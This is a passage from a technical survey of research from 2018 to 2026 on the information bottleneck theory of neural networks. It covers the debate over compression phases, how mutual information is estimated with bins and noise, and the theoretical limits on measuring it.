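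Another linear student had the same layer sizes and number of examples but was trained in small batches of 5. It overtrained badly, with its error on new data rising as training went on, and its I(X;T) didn't fall either. Saxe and colleagues blamed the overtraining on having as many examples as inputs, but by their own description the student that generalised well had the same numbers, so the cause is unclear. They also trained the original kind of tanh network on only 30% of the patterns, and it compressed substantially but still overtrained modestly.

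Together with the earlier experiments, this shows that networks can compress and generalise, compress and overtrain, generalise without compressing, or do neither. If compression were why networks generalise, the student networks that didn't compress should have done worse than they did, and the tanh network trained on 30% of the data should have done better.

The linear networks also have a limitation, which Saxe and colleagues acknowledged. Every input direction had the same variance, and the teacher's weights were independent of one another, so no part of the input was an obvious candidate for discarding. In real data, the directions that vary most may also matter most, and Saxe and colleagues had not investigated that case.

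The 2018 challenge also included an argument that does not depend on any experiment. Consider a linear network with one hidden neuron, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, so the original and rescaled networks generalise identically. But with measurement noise of variance 1, I(X;T) rises from 0.5 bits at w₁ = 1 to 3.3 bits at w₁ = 10. So the value of I(X;T) alone doesn't determine how well a network generalises, and values from different networks can't be compared directly, although such comparisons had been one of the theory's main attractions.

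### Training without randomness

Saxe and colleagues tested whether gradient noise causes compression by training tanh and ReLU networks with and without that noise. For the noisy runs, they used stochastic gradient descent with one randomly drawn example per step. For the others, they used full-batch gradient descent, which calculates the error over the whole training set before each step, so nothing is random once the starting weights are set. The tanh networks compressed about equally under both methods, and the ReLU hidden layers compressed under neither.

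They also looked at the switch from drift to diffusion, when the average gradient falls below its standard deviation. Every network they examined went through this switch, including the ReLU and linear networks that never compressed. One was a linear network with a single hidden neuron, whose weight kept growing, so I(X;T) could only rise. Their explanation is that the weights start out small and must all grow at first, which gives the gradients a consistent direction. Near the minimum, the average gradient is zero almost by definition, but the gradients for individual examples still point in different directions, so the standard deviation remains.

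Networks can therefore enter the diffusion phase without compressing, and can compress without random updates. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's finding that the start of diffusion and the start of compression shift together when the batch size changes is still interesting, but batch size also affects how fast the weights grow and how fast the error levels off, which could shift both. Saxe and colleagues also rejected the theory's inference from the entropy of the weights to H(X|T).

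I find this the hardest of their results to dispute, because the full-batch comparison doesn't depend on having the right measure of information. Both runs used the same network and the same bins, and differed only in randomness. A critic can object to the bins, but the 2017 compression phase was also measured with those bins.

### The reply and the answer to it

The revised 2017 paper in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis contains a longer reply than Tishby's comment to Quanta Magazine, mostly about measurement. The critics had used a single set of bins for each ReLU network, with a range set by the largest activation in any layer at any point in training. According to the reply, one fixed range mixes unrelated factors because the network is different at every epoch. The reply also includes a similar objection to the cloud-based method, where the noise had the same variance throughout although the size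 of the activations varied enormously.

The reply also cites studies that found compression without saturation, including three from 2018. Nash and colleagues reported compression in a ReLU network trained on MNIST, and Goldfeld and colleagues reported it with both ReLU and linear activations. Elad and colleagues found that a ReLU network compressed when training penalised large weights but not under ordinary training. On generalisation, the reply calls the linear network a toy example and points to a 2019 study in which networks that compressed more in their last layer were also more accurate.

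Saxe and colleagues answered the objection about measurement in the 2019 version. They wrote that their range for ReLU cut nothing off, because it gives the same estimate as infinitely many bins of the same width. They also argued that a better estimator would not settle the matter, because someone would still have to choose the bins or the noise. The linear networks illustrate this, since the calculation for them is exact only once a noise level is given.

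This addresses the worry about the range but not the one about the width. If one layer has very large activations late in training, a hundredth of that range may be far too coarse for another layer, or for the same layer earlier in training. Their own one-neuron model shows how much this matters. But the reply has a gap too, because adapting the noise to each layer and epoch is also a choice, and there is no basis in a noiseless network for preferring one choice over another.

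The critics narrowed their claim about ReLU. In 2018 they wrote that it does not exhibit a compression phase, and in 2019 they added "under standard training procedures" and said that functions like ReLU "do not always compress". The 2018 studies justified that change. By the end of 2018, it was fair to say that the two-phase pattern was reproducible in small tanh networks with 30 bins, and that whether a ReLU network compressed depended on how it was trained and measured. Neither finding supports a general law of deep learning.

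The reply was weaker on the other two claims. A correlation between compression and accuracy in some networks is compatible with Saxe's counterexamples. Networks that generalise without compressing are consistent with the generalisation bound but contradict the 2015 statement that compression is necessary. The revised paper still attributes compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and contains no answer to the full-batch experiment.

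### Forgetting during fitting

The critics recognised that their results seemed to conflict with common sense, because a network that generalises well has to ignore any part of the input that is pure noise. To study this, they went back to the linear student and teacher, but gave the teacher 30 inputs that affected the label and 70 that didn't. They trained the student in batches of 5 and calculated its information about each group of inputs separately.

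Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose during training, while information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. Because the student was still learning relevant information as it discarded irrelevant information, the total, plotted on the horizontal axis of the information plane, did not go through a compression phase.

This result supports a weaker version of Tishby's idea that learning is largely forgetting, but not a separate compression phase. It also comes from a linear network with a sharp division between signal and noise, which few real tasks have. The result also means that the kind of forgetting the theory was about can happen without a fall in total I(X;T). The one-neuron model shows that total I(X;T) can also fall when the network has forgotten nothing.

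Saxe and colleagues limited their conclusions to ordinary deterministic networks. They thought the bottleneck principle might still be useful for networks with built-in noise or coarse rounding. In those networks, I(X;T) is finite without added assumptions, and a training objective could explicitly reward compression.

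## Why mutual information is ill-defined in a deterministic network, 2018 to 2019

The argument over tanh and ReLU was about how to estimate I(X;T). In 2018 other researchers argued that even the exact value is useless in an ordinary network, because it is either infinite or a constant that training doesn't change. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved this for continuous inputs while asking whether networks could be trained directly on the bottleneck objective. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the same point about the plots of 2017 and 2018, and proposed adding noise inside the network so that I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights. The failure that Kolchinsky and Tracey found for labels without noise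 would remain even if mutual information could be measured perfectly.

### Infinitely many bits

The single tanh neuron that Saxe and colleagues analysed shows why the mutual information is infinite. At w = 1, the estimate of I(X;T) is 4.9 bits with 30 bins and 5.9 bits with 60. Each further halving of the bin width adds about one bit, so 30,720 bins give 14.9 bits. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that I(X;T) is the limit of such estimates as the bin width goes to zero, and here the estimates grow without bound.

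Noise would stop I(X;T) from growing as the bins shrink, because I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X). Once the bins were finer than the noise, halving their width would add about one bit to each entropy, so the difference would converge. In a deterministic network H(T|X) is zero at every bin width, so nothing offsets the growth in H(T).

This reasoning covers any layer whose activations have a continuous distribution, but many layers don't meet that condition. If a layer has more units than the input has components, for example, its activations occupy only a thin surface inside the space of possible activations. Amjad and Geiger proved a more general theorem by following the dimension of the activations through the network. Dimension here means the rate at which a version of entropy grows as the bins shrink:

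1. An input with N continuous components has dimension N.
2. For almost every weight matrix, multiplying by the weights either leaves the dimension alone or, if the next layer has fewer units than that, cuts it to the number of units.
3. The activation function stretches and squeezes distances only by limited factors, so it leaves the dimension unchanged.
4. The dimension of any layer is therefore the smallest width up to that point, which is at least 1.

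A positive dimension means H(T) grows without limit as the bins shrink, while H(T|X) stays zero, so I(X;T) is infinite. "Almost every" means the exceptions, such as an all-zero matrix, have zero volume in the space of possible weights. The theorem applies to tanh, to other smooth functions that always increase, and to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Only part of the input's distribution has to be continuous.

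With plain ReLU, I(X;T) can be finite, because ReLU sends every negative number to zero. Amjad and Geiger gave the example of two ReLU units that together compute a ramp, which is flat at zero, rises over a short interval, and is flat again. If the inputs lie in separate clumps along a line and the ramp rises in a gap between clumps, the output takes only two values, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit. If the ramp rises inside a clump instead, I(X;T) is infinite.

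Amjad and Geiger argued that I(X;T) is infinite for almost any weights in a deterministic network, so it is easy to compute, contrary to what engineers who had trained networks on the bottleneck objective had said. They added that estimators of mutual information are valid only when the true value is finite, so an estimate for such a network reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network.

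### A constant for any finite dataset

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had avoided an infinite I(X;T) by using a finite set of inputs, for which I(X;T) cannot exceed H(X), or 12 bits in their case. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the limit is 15.9 bits if all the images differ.

With tanh, however, almost every network is exactly at the ceiling. A unit with weights w gives two different inputs x and x′ the same weighted sum only if w·(x − x′) = 0, and the weights that satisfy this equation have zero volume in weight space. A finite dataset has finitely many pairs of inputs, so the weights that give at least one pair the same sum also have zero volume. For almost all weights, then, different inputs produce different sums, and tanh keeps them different because it is one-to-one. The same reasoning applies to the next layer, and to a layer with only one unit.

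So I(X;T) = H(X) and I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) in every layer at every epoch. An information plane plotted with the exact values would show all the layers at the same point throughout training.

Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the rises and falls in the earlier plots must be estimation errors, not changes in mutual information. As they shrank the bins, their curves for the 2017 network converged to 12 bits, in line with what Saxe and colleagues had found. Binning would give the right answer for a network that rounded its activations to 30 levels, but as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note, the real network doesn't round them during training or afterwards. Tiny variations in its activations can encode the whole input, even in very narrow layers.

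Mutual information that stays constant is also useless as a training objective. Amjad and Geiger pointed out that for a finite dataset, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) change only when two inputs with different activations come to share the same ones, or the reverse. This does happen with ReLU, but the objective then changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has no direction to follow.

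### What invertible maps leave unchanged

Tishby and Zaslavsky had counted the invariance of mutual information under one-to-one maps as an advantage, but Amjad and Geiger showed that it also has a drawback. In one of their examples, the inputs fall into four groups along a line, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. One network gives outputs below ½ for both groups with label 0 and above ½ for both groups with label 1. Another network also keeps the labels separate, but its outputs on each side of ½ come from one group with label 0 and one with label 1.

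The bottleneck objective has the same value for both networks, because each output determines the label and both networks have the same I(X;T). But if the groups are equally likely and the user only checks whether the output is above ½, the check gives 1 bit about the label for the first network and none for the second.

Another example concerns noise in an input with two components, x₁ and x₂. Inputs with label 0 have x₁ between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ close to 0, while inputs with label 1 have x₁ close to 0 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂, with a threshold of 0.5. Another computes x₂ alone, with a threshold of 0.25. Amjad and Geiger treat the two as equivalent under the objective. But if noise moves an input with label 1 from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.45), the first neuron misclassifies it and the second still classifies it correctly.

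Amjad and Geiger wanted a representation to be informative about the label, contain little other information about the input, let a simple rule predict the label from it, and be robust to small disturbances. The bottleneck objective covers only the first two. They also mentioned invertible networks designed by other researchers, which performed as well as the best networks of the time even though every layer kept all the information about the input.

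Training methods based on the bottleneck still worked, including the one that Alemi and his co-authors had built at Google. Amjad and Geiger observed that each of these methods had changed the objective. Alemi's method adds noise to one layer and replaces I(X;T) with an upper bound. Unlike I(X;T), the bound changes under one-to-one maps, and it is lower when the activations lie close together. Amjad and Geiger therefore credited much of the success to these modifications. They thought designing penalties for the desired properties directly might be more fruitful than repairing the bottleneck objective. Their explanation of other groups' results is plausible, but their paper is theoretical and did not test the bottleneck principle and the modifications separately.

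### When every input has one correct label

In most classification problems, the label Y is a function of the input X. Even when the true relationship is noisy, it looks like a function in the training data if each input appears only once, as in most real datasets. Kolchinsky and Tracey worked out the shape of the bottleneck curve in this case.

Two limits apply to any summary T. The data-processing inequality gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T), and no summary can hold more information about Y than there is, so I(T;Y) ≤ H(Y). To show that the best summaries reach both limits, Kolchinsky and Tracey constructed a summary T_α that equals Y with probability α and is otherwise a fixed value, whatever the input. Because Y is a function of X, you can produce T_α from X alone. You can also produce it from Y alone, and then X adds nothing about T_α once you know Y. The data-processing inequality then holds in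 both directions and

I(X;T_α) = I(T_α;Y)

As α goes from 0 to 1, this quantity rises continuously from 0 to H(Y), so these summaries trace the whole diagonal. At α = 1 the summary is the label itself. Keeping more bits about X cannot help after that, and the curve is flat:

I(T;Y) = min(I(X;T), H(Y))

The curve has a single corner, where both coordinates equal H(Y). For ten equally common digits, the corner is at 3.32 bits. Kolchinsky and Tracey drew three conclusions from this shape.

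**Varying β does not trace the curve.** For any β above 1, the two limits imply

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y)

and the label itself reaches this minimum. So every β above 1 gives the corner. As with the noiseless bit, the solution jumps to the empty summary at β = 1, and no β picks out anything in between. This is convenient for anyone who wants the smallest summary that loses nothing about the label, since the exact β doesn't matter. But it defeats the usual practice of adjusting β to get more or less compression.

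Kolchinsky and Tracey proposed squaring the compression term, so that the objective to minimise is I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y). On the diagonal, where I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = r, this equals r² − βr, which is smallest at r = β/2. Each β now gives a single point, until β/2 reaches H(Y) and the solution stays at the corner, r = H(Y).

**Trivial solutions lie everywhere on the curve.** Kolchinsky and Tracey illustrated the problem with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. T_α gives the exact class some of the time and nothing the rest of the time, yet it is optimal. Ideally, compressing the label a little would instead merge similar classes, such as border collies with golden retrievers and teapots with coffeepots. Useful summaries may exist at the same point on the curve, but the objective gives them no better score.

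Strouse and Schwab's deterministic version, which penalizes H(T), rules out T_α because T_α is random. But if the classes are the same size, it gives the same score to a summary that merges border collies with teapots as to one that merges the two dog classes. Preferring the second summary requires a measure of how similar classes are, and Tishby and colleagues designed the bottleneck in 1999 to avoid having to choose one.

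**Layers of a perfectly accurate network cannot trade prediction for compression.** In the 2017 picture, the early layers keep more information about both the input and the label, and the later layers give up some of each. But if a network classifies every training example correctly, its last layer determines the label and so holds all H(Y) bits. Earlier layers cannot hold fewer bits about the label than later ones, and no layer can hold more than H(Y), so every layer has the same I(T;Y). The later layers may have a lower I(X;T), but all layers lie on the flat part of the curve. Large networks often reach zero training error, so this case is common.

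Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used a task with slightly noisy labels, to which the exact argument doesn't apply. Kolchinsky and Tracey showed that all three problems persist approximately when Y is nearly a function of X. For instance, if a two-valued label differs from the usual value for its input one time in a thousand, and the network always predicts the usual value, I(T;Y) can differ by at most 0.011 bits between the first and last layers. If there are ten classes and 1 image in 200 has an unexpected label, the best summary at β = 2 is, by their bound, within 0.73 bits of the corner in I(X;T).

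### The corner in a trained network

Kolchinsky and Tracey demonstrated this on MNIST. They passed each image through two layers of 800 ReLU units and then a layer of two units, to which they added Gaussian noise with variance 1. These two noisy numbers were the summary T, which they could plot directly. A further layer of 800 units predicted the digit. They trained the network to predict accurately while keeping an estimate of I(X;T) low, and used the best of 20 runs for each β.

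With the ordinary objective, they found only three kinds of solution. With no weight on compression, the network predicted the training labels almost perfectly and kept about 11.5 bits of information about the image. With some weight on compression, it went to the corner, and each digit formed its own compact cluster in the plot. With more weight, all the digits collapsed into one cluster and the network predicted nothing. The collapse happened at a β of about 2.2, instead of the theoretical value of 1. (Kolchinsky and Tracey attach β to I(X;T), so this appears as 0.45 in their paper.) They attributed the gap to practical details of the optimisation.

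With the squared objective, the solutions went from ten clusters to six, then three, then one as the weight on compression increased. The clusters made little sense as summaries of handwriting. In one three-cluster solution, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently, as expected, since any division into groups of eight, one and one digits scores about the same. The network could not produce T_α itself, because it could only add Gaussian noise to a fixed function of the image, but the network's arbitrary groupings are a different example of the same weakness.

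Kolchinsky and Tracey emphasised that these problems do not depend on mutual information being infinite. The problems also occurred in their two-unit layer, where noise made I(X;T) finite.

### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues addressed the infinity by changing the network itself. They added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit:

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ

Here f_ℓ is the ordinary computation of layer ℓ, and Z_ℓ is fresh noise with the same small variance in every unit. The next layer receives the noisy values, so later layers cannot distinguish two inputs whose values at layer ℓ differ by much less than the noise. The noise makes I(X;T) finite for continuous inputs. For a finite dataset, I(X;T) can fall below H(X), and it changes smoothly with the weights.

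They wanted the randomness to be part of how the network operates, not something an observer adds while measuring. They also wanted it to be equally strong in every direction, like the coarsening from equal-width bins, so that the results would help explain the earlier estimates. Most of all, they wanted the noisy network to behave like the networks people use.

To check that a noisy network behaves like an ordinary one, Goldfeld and colleagues trained small image classifiers on MNIST with different amounts of noise, starting each one from eight sets of random weights. Without noise, the networks made 50 errors on average on the validation images. They made 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 51 with 0.1, but 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. They also compared the activations of the noisy and noiseless networks by the angle between them, and found that with little noise the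 activations were similar, though less so in the two middle layers. So noise of up to about 0.1 seems harmless on this task, and a noisy network is a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary one. However, MNIST is an easy task, and the activations were not identical.

### From compression to clustering

The reason I(X;T) falls in a noisy network is easiest to see in one neuron. Goldfeld and colleagues considered a neuron with four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where the first three have one label and 3 has another. The neuron outputs tanh(wx + b) plus noise with standard deviation 0.01. They compared it to a communication channel in which the four values of tanh(wx + b) are the symbols and the noise blurs them. I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of symbols a receiver can tell apart.

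Suppose w = 0.5 and b = 0. The four outputs before noise are −0.91, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.91. They are far apart compared with the noise, so T identifies the input and I(X;T) is 2 bits. If instead w = 5 and b = −10, the first three outputs are within 0.0001 of −1 and the fourth is within 0.0001 of 1. The noise hides the differences among the first three, and I(X;T) falls to 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label. The neuron has reached the corner of the bottleneck curve by mapping inputs with the same label close together.

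Goldfeld and colleagues reported that this happens in larger noisy networks too. As training went on, activations for inputs of the same class tended to gather into clusters, which were tighter in deeper layers. I(X;T) fell in some networks and not in others, but it tracked the degree of clustering in all of them. They call the clustering geometric because it concerns distances between activations.

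Goldfeld and colleagues then returned to deterministic networks, where I(X;T) cannot fall. Using several measures of clustering that work with or without noise, they found that classes cluster during training there as well. One of those measures was the old binned estimate, which is high when the inputs are spread over many bins and low when many inputs share a few. They concluded that the 2017 experiments had tracked clustering, not loss of information.

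Whether the clusters follow the classes must be checked separately, because the binned estimate also falls in Saxe and colleagues' single-neuron model, which has no labels.

Amjad and Geiger welcomed the result as a partial rehabilitation of the compression term. Tight, well-separated clusters are useful because a simple rule can tell them apart and a small disturbance won't move an input from one cluster to another. A low I(X;T) doesn't guarantee that the representation will be easy to classify or robust to small disturbances.

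### The noise as part of the answer

As with the earlier estimates, someone has to choose the amount of noise. In the neuron above, the same two settings of the weights give different results depending on the noise level:

| Standard deviation of the noise | I(X;T) at w = 0.5, b = 0 | I(X;T) at w = 5, b = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.00 bits | 1.50 bits |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
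| 0 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |

If training moved the weights from the first setting to the second, an observer would report strong compression, mild compression or none, depending on which row they used. Goldfeld and colleagues plotted the information in their neuron for several noise levels.

Goldfeld and colleagues answer that the noise is part of the network, so its level is a design decision like the number of layers. They wrote that an engineer would ideally tune it for the best performance on held-out data, and I(X;T) would then be a fact about the tuned network. On MNIST, however, networks with noise of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 made practically the same number of errors, so performance doesn't single out one level. They also said that they sometimes used more noise than was best for performance, because less noise requires more samples for an accurate estimate. In those cases, the I(X;T) they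 reported depended partly on how much noise they needed to estimate it.

Putting the noise inside the network solves one difficulty. When the noise exists only in the measurement, rescaling the weights can change I(X;T) without changing the network's output, as Saxe and colleagues had shown. Amjad and Geiger therefore recommended adapting the noise or the bins to the size of the activations. In a network with built-in noise, shrinking the activations makes the noise relatively stronger for every later layer, so the lower I(X;T) reflects a real change in what the network can do. But the 2017 theory was about networks without noise, which undergo no such change.

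Choosing the noise also brings back the kind of judgement about which differences matter that the 1999 method was supposed to remove. Noise of a given size makes two activations effectively indistinguishable if they are much closer together than that size. Like the distortion function in rate-distortion theory, this judgement comes from the engineer rather than the data. The objection applies less to the claim about clustering than to the claim about bits, because Goldfeld and colleagues also found clustering in deterministic networks, using several different measures.

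## What better measurements found, 2018 to 2026

By 2020, information plane experiments had given conflicting results on whether I(X;T) falls late in training, an effect called compression. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) compared 20 sets of experiments and found compression in six, no compression in five, and mixed results in the other nine.

Geiger did not think these results contradicted one another. An estimate depends on the bin width or the amount of noise, so information planes made with different estimators show different things, even though their axes have the same labels.

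He also collected estimates that cannot have been close to the true mutual information. Information about the input can't increase from one layer to the next, but in one network the binned estimate was higher throughout training for the fourth hidden layer, which had 12 units, than for the third, which had 2. In another study, a network classified 96.93% of handwritten digits correctly, which requires at least 3 bits of information about the digit, but the estimate for its last layer was about 1 bit.

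### Bins that adjust to the activations

Tishby's side had objected that Saxe and colleagues used one range of bins for every layer and epoch of a ReLU network. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters. They used the 4,096 patterns from 2017 and, for each activation function, trained 50 networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units from different random starting weights.

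"Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks" found that the largest activation in a ReLU network could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. With bins wide enough for the largest values, all the activations of some layers fell into the lowest bin. The paper therefore set new bin edges for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. If growing weights make all the activations in a layer ten times larger, the edges scale with them and the estimate stays the same.

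They made a similar change to the method that treats each activation as a small Gaussian cloud, by scaling the variance of the noise with the layer's largest activation. (This corrects only part of the problem. If the variance grows in proportion to the activations, the typical size of the noise grows only with their square root.)

The new estimators changed the result. In one ReLU network, no hidden layer showed compression with fixed noise, but two did with adjusted noise. Chelombiev and colleagues concluded that the older estimators "consistently underestimate" compression. But an estimate can be too low only if there is a true amount to compare it with, and a network without noise has none because, as they noted themselves, its mutual information is infinite.

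Their comparison of random starts does not depend on which estimator is right. Among ReLU networks that differed only in their starting weights, some compressed first and then fitted, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers barely moved on the information plane. These movements mostly cancelled in the average over 50 networks, so I(X;T) looked stable. An average over many runs can hide compression in individual networks, and single runs, like those Saxe and colleagues reported for MNIST, may not be typical.

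The activation function also affected compression, and saturation was not the only reason. Networks with tanh compressed most, but those with ELU, Swish or a centred version of softplus also compressed on average, even though these functions keep growing for large inputs instead of saturating.

The clearest late compression in a ReLU network came from weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective. With this penalty, I(X;T) fell late in training, especially in the layers nearer the input. All the layers moved towards a single point on the information plane, and a stronger penalty brought them closer together. Geiger suggested that weight decay leaves many ReLU units stuck at zero, which has an effect similar to saturation.

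These curves are still hard to interpret. Geiger pointed out that bins with equal counts are narrowest where activations crowd together, so two activations the same distance apart can fall into different bins in one epoch and the same bin in another. He interpreted the adjusted-noise results as a sign that the activations had clustered. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledged that they had not rigorously derived their estimators and that their networks were very small.

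### Networks whose information can be calculated

Other researchers avoided estimation by studying networks in which I(X;T) is finite and can be calculated. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues, 2018) uses a formula from the statistical physics of disordered materials. The formula gives the entropy of a layer in a very wide network with random weights as the solution of an optimisation problem with only a few variables, so the entropy can be calculated without counting samples.

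The formula requires each weight matrix to be random up to rotation and independent of the others. Ordinary training destroys this property, so Gabrié and colleagues wrote each matrix as a random rotation, then a stretch along each axis, then another random rotation, and let training change only the stretches. A layer with 1,500 inputs and 1,500 outputs then has 1,500 trainable numbers instead of 2.25 million. They also assumed a tiny amount of noise (variance 0.00001) inside each unit, a choice they called "somewhat arbitrary". They included this noise when they calculated information, but not when they trained or tested the network.

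They used the formula to check the two sample-based estimators that Saxe and colleagues had used alongside binning. The test networks had layers of 1,000 units with random weights of increasing size, and the estimators used 1,000 samples. For linear and hardtanh layers (hardtanh is a version of tanh made of straight lines), the estimators followed the right trend but gave values that were too high. For ReLU, the estimated entropy grew as fast as in a linear network, while the formula gave half that rate, as one would expect when ReLU sets half of the inputs to zero. The estimators therefore overstated how fast entropy rises with the weights in a wide ReLU layer, which weakens the evidence against compression that relied on them.

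Gabrié and colleagues then followed I(X;T) through training. In a linear network learning from a linear teacher, it rose throughout, as Saxe and colleagues had found. They next used a task with more structure. Each input consisted of 500 numbers generated from a hidden code of 100 numbers, plus a little noise. The label was the sign of the first number in the code, so the other 99 affected only the input. A network with ReLU layers and another with hardtanh layers both reached over 99% accuracy on new data. In both, I(X;T) fell in every hidden layer for most of training, after a brief initial rise in some layers that lasted longer with hardtanh.

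So compression can occur with ReLU and without binning. The experiment does not show whether the activation function or the data caused the difference, because the linear network had a different task and inputs with no structure to discard. The formula has been proven only for networks with two nonlinear layers and random Gaussian weights. Gabrié and colleagues checked it against exact results as linear networks trained, and assumed it also holds for nonlinear ones.

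Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, made the information finite by rounding every activation during training to one of 256 evenly spaced values (8 bits) between the smallest and largest in its layer. The next layer received the rounded values, so the network lost any information that rounding removed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had rounded activations to 30 bins only to measure the information, and their network computed with the unrounded values.

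They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks on the 4,096 patterns. The output layer went through fitting and compression in both. Only the last hidden layer of the tanh networks compressed, and I(X;T) also fell slightly partway through its fitting phase. In the other hidden tanh layers, I(X;T) stayed almost constant near its maximum. No hidden layer compressed in the ReLU networks, and I(X;T) in the last one rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs.

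Networks with 32-bit activations lost almost no information between layers. Networks with 4-bit activations had information planes that resembled the earlier binned ones, but they fitted the data slightly worse. Lorenzen and colleagues inferred that the earlier binned estimates had ignored information that the network needed.

They also repeated the older measurements on ordinary networks. With 30 bins, tanh networks showed the two phases reported in 2017. With 100 bins, ReLU networks showed no compression, as reported in 2018. With 30 bins, the estimates for ReLU networks broke down, and information about the label appeared to increase from one layer to a later one.

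In a ReLU network trained on MNIST with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, I(X;T) fell slightly in the ReLU layers after about 1,500 of 3,000 epochs. However, this network reached only about 90% accuracy. Most of the less constricted networks tested reached about 95% or more, and their hidden layers lost so little information that I(X;T) stayed close to its maximum. Late compression was visible only in networks whose architecture left very little room for information.

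Geiger describes another exact result, by Nguyen and Choi. Each unit in their network outputs 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous layer, so they could calculate the information directly. On the 4,096 patterns, I(X;T) rose throughout training. There was still no compression phase when they added a version of the bottleneck objective that rewards low I(X;T).

### What a sample of images can establish

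Calculating information exactly requires knowing the distribution of inputs. The 4,096 patterns are all available and equally likely, so their distribution is known. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so researchers have to estimate information from a sample, which limits what they can establish.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied methods that use N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high probability for any distribution. They proved that a lower bound on entropy with this guarantee cannot exceed ln(2kN²), where k is a constant. The same limit applies to mutual information, because mutual information can't exceed entropy and so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on entropy.

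You can see why by thinking about repeated images. Suppose a sample contains 50,000 images, all different. They could have come from a source with an unlimited supply of images, or from one that picks at random from 250 billion. The chance of any repeat among 50,000 draws from the limited source is only about 0.5%, so a sample from either source would almost certainly have no repeats. The limited source has an entropy of log₂(250 billion), or about 38 bits, so a method that returned more than 38 bits for such samples would be wrong nearly every time the source was the limited one.

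*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version of the limit equal to ln N, which is 15.6 bits for 50,000 samples. The versions differ by about a factor of two, but both grow only with the logarithm of the sample size. Even under the looser one, guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 10¹⁴ samples. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits to store uncompressed, so a layer could contain far more information about a photograph than could be guaranteed from any dataset.

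The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every distribution, so estimates based on assumptions about the distribution can exceed its limit. Gabrié and colleagues assumed particular distributions for the inputs and weights and calculated information without samples. Lorenzen and colleagues assumed that the dataset is the whole distribution, which is true of the 4,096 patterns. For MNIST, this assumption limits I(X;T) to at most 16.1 bits. It also makes their results exact for the 70,000 images, but they guarantee nothing about handwritten digits in general.

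Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, relied on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that real data vary in far fewer ways than they have components. A picture of a rectangle may have a thousand pixels, but its position, width and height determine all of them. Compressing the images to those few numbers without loss leaves the mutual information unchanged and makes it much easier to estimate.

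They tested the method on pairs of artificial pictures of rectangles and blurred spots, generated with a known amount of mutual information. They compressed the pictures with an autoencoder, a network trained to reduce its input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They then estimated the information using classical estimators based on the distances between neighbouring points. These estimators worked well on the compressed pictures with 5,000 samples, but failed completely on the uncompressed ones.

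Next, they trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The network used leaky ReLU activations. They added a little noise after each layer to keep the information finite, as Goldfeld and colleagues had done. They compressed each image to four numbers with an autoencoder and each layer's output to four numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

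They found no clear large-scale compression phase. I(X;T) rose and fell at different times in different layers, and there may have been several fitting phases and several compression phases. The first switch from fitting to compression came as the loss began to fall faster, whereas in the 2017 account compression started once the training error was already small.

How much this shows about the whole network depends on what the compression discarded. Butakov and colleagues cite an estimate that MNIST images vary in about 12 or 13 ways, and that 3 to 10 are enough for the main features, so four numbers leave out some of that variation. They also proved that the linear compression that best reconstructs the data can discard any amount of information, even all of it, because a direction with little variation can still contain the information that matters. Since compression can't add information,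 their method in effect estimates a lower bound on I(X;T), which can stay level while the true value falls.

### Binary networks in 2026

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (May 2026), Nothnagel and Geiger used networks small enough to estimate mutual information by counting states. Each hidden unit in the layers they measured outputs 0 or 1, so a layer of d units has at most 2^d states and can hold at most d bits. The network is deterministic, so I(X;T) equals H(T), which they estimated from how often each state occurred.

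Estimating entropy by counting how often each state occurs is unreliable when the sample is small relative to the number of possible states. One illustration used 1,000 random binary strings. For fair bits, the true entropy grows by one bit with each added digit. The estimate began to fall short at seven or eight digits and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because nearly every string in the sample was then different and the estimate depended only on the sample size.

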